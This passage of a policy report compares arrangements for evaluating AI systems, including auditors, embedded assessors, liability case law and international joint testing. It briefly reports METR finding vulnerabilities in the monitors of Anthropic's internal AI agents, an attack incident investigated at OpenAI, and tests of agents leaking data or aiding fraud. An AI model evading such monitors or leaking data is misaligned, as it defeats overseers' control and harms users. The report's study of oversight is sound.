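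Accreditation should make incompetent testing less common, but the company being tested still chooses and usually pays the tester, and can narrow the scope of the test. A government could fix some of these problems when it buys AI itself. GovTech already offers Singapore's agencies a testing service called Litmus, with 1,600 test prompts and a default threshold of 95% safe answers. An agency buying a housing chatbot could set the thresholds itself, keep some of its questions secret from the supplier, and refuse to pay until the chatbot passed.

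## Who is responsible for the evaluation and its result

A council buying a chatbot can set the pass mark, keep the test questions secret and reject the product. In most other arrangements, different organisations do these jobs, and the one that finds a danger often cannot stop the release.

| Arrangement | Who sets the standard | Who tests | Who decides on release | Who sees the results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
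| AISI (Britain) | AISI designs the tests; developers set their own limits | AISI | The developer | AISI and the developer; AISI publishes some |
| CAISI's agreements (United States) | CAISI | CAISI, with help from other agencies | The developer | The government and the developer; CAISI publishes a few |
| Executive Order 14409 (United States) | The director of the NSA | Federal agencies | Formally, the developer | The government and probably the developer |
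| Filing (China) | Standards bodies and the internet regulator | The company, then officials | The internet regulator | The company and officials |
| High-risk systems (EU, from December 2027) | The AI Act and European standards bodies | Usually the developer, sometimes a notified body | The developer, after the assessment | The developer; authorities on request |
| Most capable general-purpose models (EU) | The AI Act and the Code of Practice | The developer, usually with outside evaluators | The developer | The developer and the AI Office |
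| AI medical devices (United States) | The FDA | The company | The FDA | The company and the FDA; the public gets a summary |
| Toolkits (Singapore and Japan) | The company, with government guidance | The company or a tester it hires | The company | Anyone the company chooses to tell |

Only the Chinese regulator and the FDA routinely keep products off the market until they are satisfied. A European notified body will have similar power over the few systems that need its certificate. The people a system might harm rarely see more than a summary of the evaluation.

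### When one agency sets the threshold and applies it

Under the American order, the director of the NSA both sets the classified threshold and decides which models cross it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that this leaves no outsider with the expertise to catch a mistake. Suppose the threshold is a score of 60, and a model scores 57 with one set of prompts and 64 with another. If the office that set the threshold also chooses the prompts, it can decide whether the model crosses it. The NSA also breaks into foreign networks as part of its work, so it might want a month with a powerful hacking model whether or not the model was dangerous to the public.

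The article proposes that the Defense Department appoint federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, as assessors. Their agreements with the government restrict outside work, so they don't depend on developers for money, and they already have secure buildings and qualified staff. Federal agencies would still make the final decision. NIST would publish criteria for the "trusted partners" who get covered models early, which would make it harder to favour a friendly company.

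The government would then have a second measurement by someone who had not chosen the threshold. But the Defense Department, which includes the NSA, funds several of these centres, so the assessors would be more independent of developers than of the government. The director could also overrule them in secret. The FDA both writes requirements for devices and decides whether devices meet them. This is less worrying because companies can read the requirements, appeal within the agency and go to court. Publishing the NSA's procedure and allowing appeals might therefore help as much as adding an assessor.

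### Testing by the state

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) suggests that regulators could eventually decide whether to authorise potentially dangerous models, using independent tests by bodies such as AISI. If the tests did not show that a model and its safeguards were acceptably safe, the regulator could demand more tests, stronger safeguards or further training. The scheme would cover models whose training took more than 10^26 calculations, ten times the EU's threshold for systemic risk. Belfield expects it to affect only five to ten companies, but concedes that the case for it would be much weaker if developers could build dangerous models with fewer calculations.

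A government evaluator can use secret information that a private firm will never see. It can compare a model's methods with those of foreign hackers whom the government's intelligence services are watching, and it can test knowledge of weapons without publishing the questions. It also doesn't depend on the developer for business. If it stops a release, voters can hold the government accountable for that decision.

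Governments struggle to match the industry's salaries, and taxpayers bear the cost unless developers pay fees. Political abuse is the more serious problem, because a government may also buy AI for its army, promote its national companies and want good press before an election. For example, outsiders still cannot tell whether the June restrictions on Anthropic's models had anything to do with the company's dispute with the Pentagon. AISI cannot block a release, which leaves politicians less power to abuse but also gives the public less protection.

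### Testing by independent auditors

*Frontier AI Auditing* describes private auditors who would get secure access to a developer's confidential information and check its safety claims against it. They would examine the whole company, including how it protects its models from theft, how its staff use them internally and how its managers make decisions about safety. The paper sets out four levels of assurance:

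- Level 1 is the most that outside evaluators do today. They rely heavily on what the company tells them and mostly assess a particular system.
- Level 2 gives auditors more confidential information and covers risks across the company. The paper recommends it as a near-term goal for the leading developers.
- Levels 3 and 4 would require auditors to take less and less on trust. At level 4, they could rule out the possibility that the company had deceived them about anything important. Nobody can yet carry out audits at either level.

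These levels would show readers how much to trust a favourable audit. A level 1 auditor who reports that a company monitors its AI agents may largely be repeating the company's own account. The paper also recommends that each finding lapse automatically when an assumption behind it is no longer true, for example because the developer has changed the model. AISI's two tests of different versions of Mythos Preview, a month apart, show why this is necessary.

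Private auditors can pay higher salaries than a ministry, and a government would find it harder to use them against a company it dislikes. But they usually depend on income from the companies they audit. In 2000 the energy company Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, about $52 million, more than half of it for work other than the audit. Andersen approved accounts that concealed the company's debts, and Enron collapsed in 2001. Congress then created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board to inspect auditors.

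*Frontier AI Auditing* proposes a similar body for AI. The government would approve its standards, and the body could withdraw an auditor's accreditation. Auditors would have to disclose their financial ties to developers, use standard terms so that a company could not shop around for an easy audit, and wait before taking a job with a developer. The paper also calls for urgent work on other ways to pay auditors. One option is to charge developers a levy and let the supervising body choose the auditor, which would give developers less influence.

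Some of this is becoming law. Illinois's SB 315 requires large frontier developers to hire a third party every year to audit their compliance with the state's rules, according to Charnock and colleagues. But an annual audit may come months after a release, and a company can comply with its published safety policy even if that policy is weak.

### Testing by the developer, with inspection

Under the third option, the developer tests its own system and the state inspects the work. The EU chose this for most high-risk systems. Developers already have the necessary staff, computers and confidential information, and they can test every version of a model. The state pays only for inspectors, who do not have to check every product.

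The conflict of interest is worse than with auditors because the developer both produces the evidence and pays for it. If a company runs a test five times and files only the best result, an inspector who reads only the file will not learn about the other four. The inspector also has to examine the company's computers and talk to its staff.

Charnock and colleagues propose embedded assessors, who would have access similar to an employee's and would usually work in the developer's offices. Inspectors already work this way in nuclear power, banking and meat production.

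Two pilots took place in 2026. In March, one person from METR spent three weeks attacking the systems that monitor Anthropic's internal AI agents, and found several vulnerabilities the company had not known about. Testing a model through an external interface would probably have missed them. In July and August, METR and Redwood Research, another research organisation, spent six days at OpenAI investigating the attack on Hugging Face. This second pilot fell well short of employee-like access. They could not question the model involved or directly access the relevant infrastructure data, and they had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable.

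Developers worry that assessors will see trade secrets, uncover something that leads to a lawsuit, and take up staff time. Charnock and colleagues suggest restricting what assessors can take out of the building and requiring them to wait before joining a competitor. The developer could remove sensitive details from a public report, but not findings that were merely embarrassing. The assessors would say whether the missing details affected their conclusions. Assessors would take serious concerns to a senior employee, then to the board or another oversight body, and eventually to the government if nobody dealt with the concerns.

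The main problem is that assessors currently work at a company's invitation, and the company can influence them by threatening to withdraw it. Assessors who work beside the same people for years may also start to share their assumptions. A government could address both problems by legally requiring companies to give assessors access and by rotating the assessors, who could be officials or accredited auditors.

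### When a medical device has official approval

None of these arrangements determines who pays if a system passes and then harms somebody. The victim might sue the developer, the organisation that used the system, the tester or the government. The most useful precedents concern medical devices and a vaccine.

In 1996 a doctor inflated a balloon catheter in Charles Riegel's artery beyond the pressure stated on its label, and it burst. Riegel sued the manufacturer, Medtronic, claiming among other things that the design was defective. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the US Supreme Court ruled eight to one for the company. The catheter had passed premarket approval, the FDA's strictest form of review, and a 1976 federal law prevents states from adding their own safety requirements to the FDA's. The court reasoned that a jury would add such a requirement if it decided under state law that the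 design should have been safer. A patient can still sue if the company broke the FDA's requirements and state law imposes the same duty.

The court had reached a different result in *Medtronic v. Lohr* (1996), about a pacemaker part that the FDA had cleared through the 510(k) process. The FDA had checked mainly whether the part resembled an earlier one, so its clearance did not bar claims about the design. According to figures the court cited, a 510(k) review took 20 hours on average, while a premarket approval took 1,200.

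Most makers of AI medical devices don't get the protection that Medtronic got in 2008, because very few of these devices have premarket approval. Developers of other AI get even less protection, because no federal law shields them from lawsuits over a model that CAISI has tested, and neither CAISI's agreements nor the June order imposes safety requirements that could displace state law. If Congress created an agency to approve AI models, it would have to decide whether approval protected developers from lawsuits. Such protection would encourage companies to accept strict review, but victims would bear the losses from anything the reviewers missed.

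### When the government makes the mistake

In 1979, two-month-old Kevan Berkovitz caught polio from an oral vaccine and was left almost completely paralysed. His family sued the US government, arguing that officials had licensed the vaccine without first receiving the test data required by law, and had later released a batch that did not meet the safety standard.

American law generally protects the government from claims over its officials' policy judgements. In *Berkovitz v. United States* (1988), the Supreme Court held unanimously that this protection does not apply when officials skip a specific step that a rule requires, because the rule leaves them no choice. The court allowed the case to continue, but did not decide whether the officials had broken the rules. Four years earlier, it had rejected claims over a fatal fire on an airliner, because the aviation agency was free to decide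 how closely to check each aircraft design.

A person harmed by a model that CAISI had tested would probably face the same obstacle as the airliner's victims. No law specifies which tests CAISI must run, so a decision to leave one out looks like a policy judgement. A victim could cite *Berkovitz* if the secret framework under the June order requires officials to finish a test before they clear partners, and they cleared partners without finishing it. But the victim would first have to find out what the framework requires, and then show that the missing test caused the harm and that a private organisation would be liable for the same mistake.

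### When a private certifier misses a fraud

The French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) filled breast implants with industrial silicone instead of the approved medical gel. Hundreds of thousands of women around the world received its implants. PIP went bankrupt after French authorities discovered the fraud in 2010, and many of the women sued TÜV Rheinland, the German notified body that had certified PIP's quality system.

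In 2017 the EU's Court of Justice ruled on questions from the case of Elisabeth Schmitt, a German patient. It held that notified bodies had no general duty to make surprise inspections, test the devices or examine the manufacturer's business records. But if they had evidence that a device might not comply, they had to take all the steps necessary to meet their obligations. National law would determine whether they had to compensate patients.

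Germany's highest civil court then rejected Schmitt's claim, while a Paris appeal court found in 2021 that TÜV Rheinland had been negligent. In 2020 the Court of Justice held that EU law did not stop PIP's French insurer from limiting its cover to harm that occurred in France. A woman's chance of compensation therefore depended heavily on where she had her operation. The EU has since required notified bodies that certify higher-risk medical devices to carry out surprise inspections.

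A notified body that approves a faulty face-recognition system under the AI Act will not automatically owe compensation to someone the police wrongly arrest because of it. The victim's case would be stronger if the body had ignored a warning, such as records showing that the developer had bought far fewer photographs than it claimed to have used. The Act requires notified bodies to carry liability insurance unless the state takes on the risk. These rulings do not help a job applicant harmed by an unfair hiring tool that its developer assessed, because there is no certifier to sue.

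### What law applies to AI now

The AI Act doesn't give victims a right to compensation, but the EU's revised Product Liability Directive lets them claim it without proving that the manufacturer was careless. The directive covers software, including AI, that goes on sale after 9 December 2026. Courts must presume that a product is defective if it breaks mandatory safety rules meant to prevent the kind of harm the victim suffered, or if the manufacturer fails to disclose relevant evidence when a court orders it to. A manufacturer can still be liable for a product that passed a conformity assessment.

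The directive covers injury, damage to property and loss of data, but not purely financial loss. A family that misses out on a housing benefit because of the council's chatbot would have to rely on other national law. The European Commission proposed a separate, fault-based directive on AI liability but withdrew it in 2025.

In the United States, most claims depend on state law about negligence and defective products. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida allowed product liability claims to proceed against Character.AI, a company that offers chatbot companions. The ruling showed that at least one court would treat a chatbot app as a product, though it did not establish that the app was defective. American courts generally treat following safety rules as evidence of care, but not as an automatic defense.

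In the decision closest to the council's case, a small claims tribunal in British Columbia, Canada, ordered Air Canada in 2024 to compensate a passenger whom its website chatbot had misinformed about discounted fares. The tribunal rejected the airline's suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. The decision does not bind other courts, but its reasoning would also apply to a council that lets a chatbot advise residents. A certificate would not make the advice correct, though it might help the council show that it had taken reasonable care.

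A bad test result can increase a developer's liability. If AISI warns a company about a dangerous flaw and the company releases the model anyway, a victim can use the warning to show that the company knew about the flaw. This gives careful companies a reason to fix the flaw, but it may also lead others to avoid tests or leave the results unrecorded. A legal duty to test and keep records would remove the advantage of doing so.

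### Which country tests first

In April 2024 Britain and the United States agreed to test models jointly and share access to them, according to UK AISI. In September 2026 the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from UK AISI until American officials had tested them. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) reports that the request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director and that a British official confirmed it. Anthropic had already withheld Mythos 5.1 from UK AISI and limited it to American organisations.

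A senior American official gave Politico two reasons for asking OpenAI and Anthropic to hold models back from British testers: the developers were American companies, and the United States wanted to secure its own systems before sharing the models with partners. *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026), a Reuters story in Deccan Chronicle, reports that the White House was weighing the security risks of increasingly capable models at the time. An American hospital would benefit from a few weeks' head start on repairs, but British hospitals use much of the same software and would be exposed for longer if attackers obtained a similar model.

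Testing in sequence also takes longer. If the American review lasted 30 days and AISI then needed three weeks, testing would take more than seven weeks. A developer in a hurry would probably release the model before AISI had finished, so the public would lose the benefit of a second team looking for different faults.

The Telegraph reported on 11 October that the administration had reversed its position. Representatives for President Trump, OpenAI and Anthropic did not immediately comment, according to The Straits Times. So AISI's early access had depended on the American government's goodwill as well as the companies'. A British law requiring access would help if a company was reluctant, but if the American government used export controls to forbid sharing, the company would have to break one country's law or keep its model out of Britain.

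### The International Network

AISI and CAISI belong to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which began in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. The other members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore and South Korea; China is not a member.

In February 2026 the Network announced that its members had agreed on eight principles, which UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* sets out. They include deciding what a test is for before running it, describing it well enough for others to repeat it, stating how uncertain the results are, and considering different languages and cultures. Members had not agreed on how much to disclose about dangerous capabilities, or on how to test whole systems as opposed to models. CAISI called the consensus "preliminary"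 and said it would continue to advocate for American interests in the Network. The principles set no pass marks and do not oblige members to accept each other's results.

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science finished its first detailed guide, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), in July. The guide mainly covers automated tests of capability. It leaves out tests of safeguards, agent tests, human uplift studies and how to interpret results. A government deciding whether Mythos Preview was safe to release would need much of what the guide leaves out. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) reports that the Network's members intend to work next on common problems in evaluation, especially of agents.

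Members have also published three joint tests. Nine members, not including the United States, took part in the third. *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that Singapore led tests of whether AI agents would leak sensitive information or help with fraud, while Britain led the cyber tests. Members translated the leak and fraud tasks from English into eight other languages. They mainly aimed to improve the testing methods, and the report does not name the models.

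*Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek et al., 2026) examines who did what in all three exercises. The institutes that led each exercise also ran the models. Kenya, the only African member, first labelled results and later wrote tasks about fraud, but the researchers found no record that it had run a model. The paper argues that taking part in a test does not enable a country to conduct one, because the country would need its own access to models and computers. Kenya's contribution was still useful, since a test written only in London or Singapore might miss kinds of fraud that are common in Nairobi.

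Smaller groups can also run additional tests together. Singapore and South Korea followed up the third exercise with a test of whether agents leak data during 12 routine tasks, such as helping a new employee start work. *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) reports results from both institutes' versions of the test. Britain and the United States also tested Kimi K3 together in July.

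### Why a pass in one country may not count in another

In the third joint test, two AI models judged whether the agents had behaved safely. They disagreed with human judges on 15% to 41% of the tasks, depending on the judge and the language. The AI judges were usually more lenient than people, but stricter in Mandarin Chinese. A country that relied on an AI judge could therefore pass a model that another country's human judges would fail.

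The samples were also small. Each model faced 156 tasks per language, so a pass rate near 50% is uncertain by about 8 percentage points either way. In the cyber tests, faults in the test environment affected 13% to 40% of the tasks that the agents failed. Doubling the token limit from 2.5 million to 5 million barely changed those agents' results, but a country that kept that limit would badly underestimate newer models.

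A result in one language may also mislead when applied to another. The agents sometimes did less harm in Farsi than in English, apparently because they could not finish the harmful task. Canada's testers expected the agents to become less safe in Farsi as their Farsi improved. An institute that recorded only the safe outcome would have wrongly attributed it to a safeguard.

Better methods would not remove every obstacle to relying on another country's evaluation. A Chinese filing shows that a service passed checks on political content, which does not help a European authority judge a hiring tool. The FDA's clearance of a mammogram tool is little evidence of how well it works for patients in Kenya. Countries also keep some evidence secret, for good reasons. In an article for the Network, Canada's institute argues for openness about a test's purpose and methods, but would withhold dangerous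 details and questions that developers could train on. A foreign government would then have to trust a result it could not fully check.

Many countries could not run the tests themselves. Qiao and colleagues compared 24 countries and found that most had better prepared institutions than technical evaluation and verification. They recommend that countries coordinate their tests so that others can compare and review the evidence.

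Governments could share that evidence and still make their own decisions. Under the Medical Device Single Audit Program, Australia, Brazil, Canada, Japan and the United States can already use the same audit of a manufacturer's quality system, but each country decides for itself which devices to allow. A similar program for AI might let Canada use a British cyber test if AISI disclosed the model version, the computing budget and the state of the safeguards. Canada could then test the model in French and decide whether the remaining risk was acceptable.
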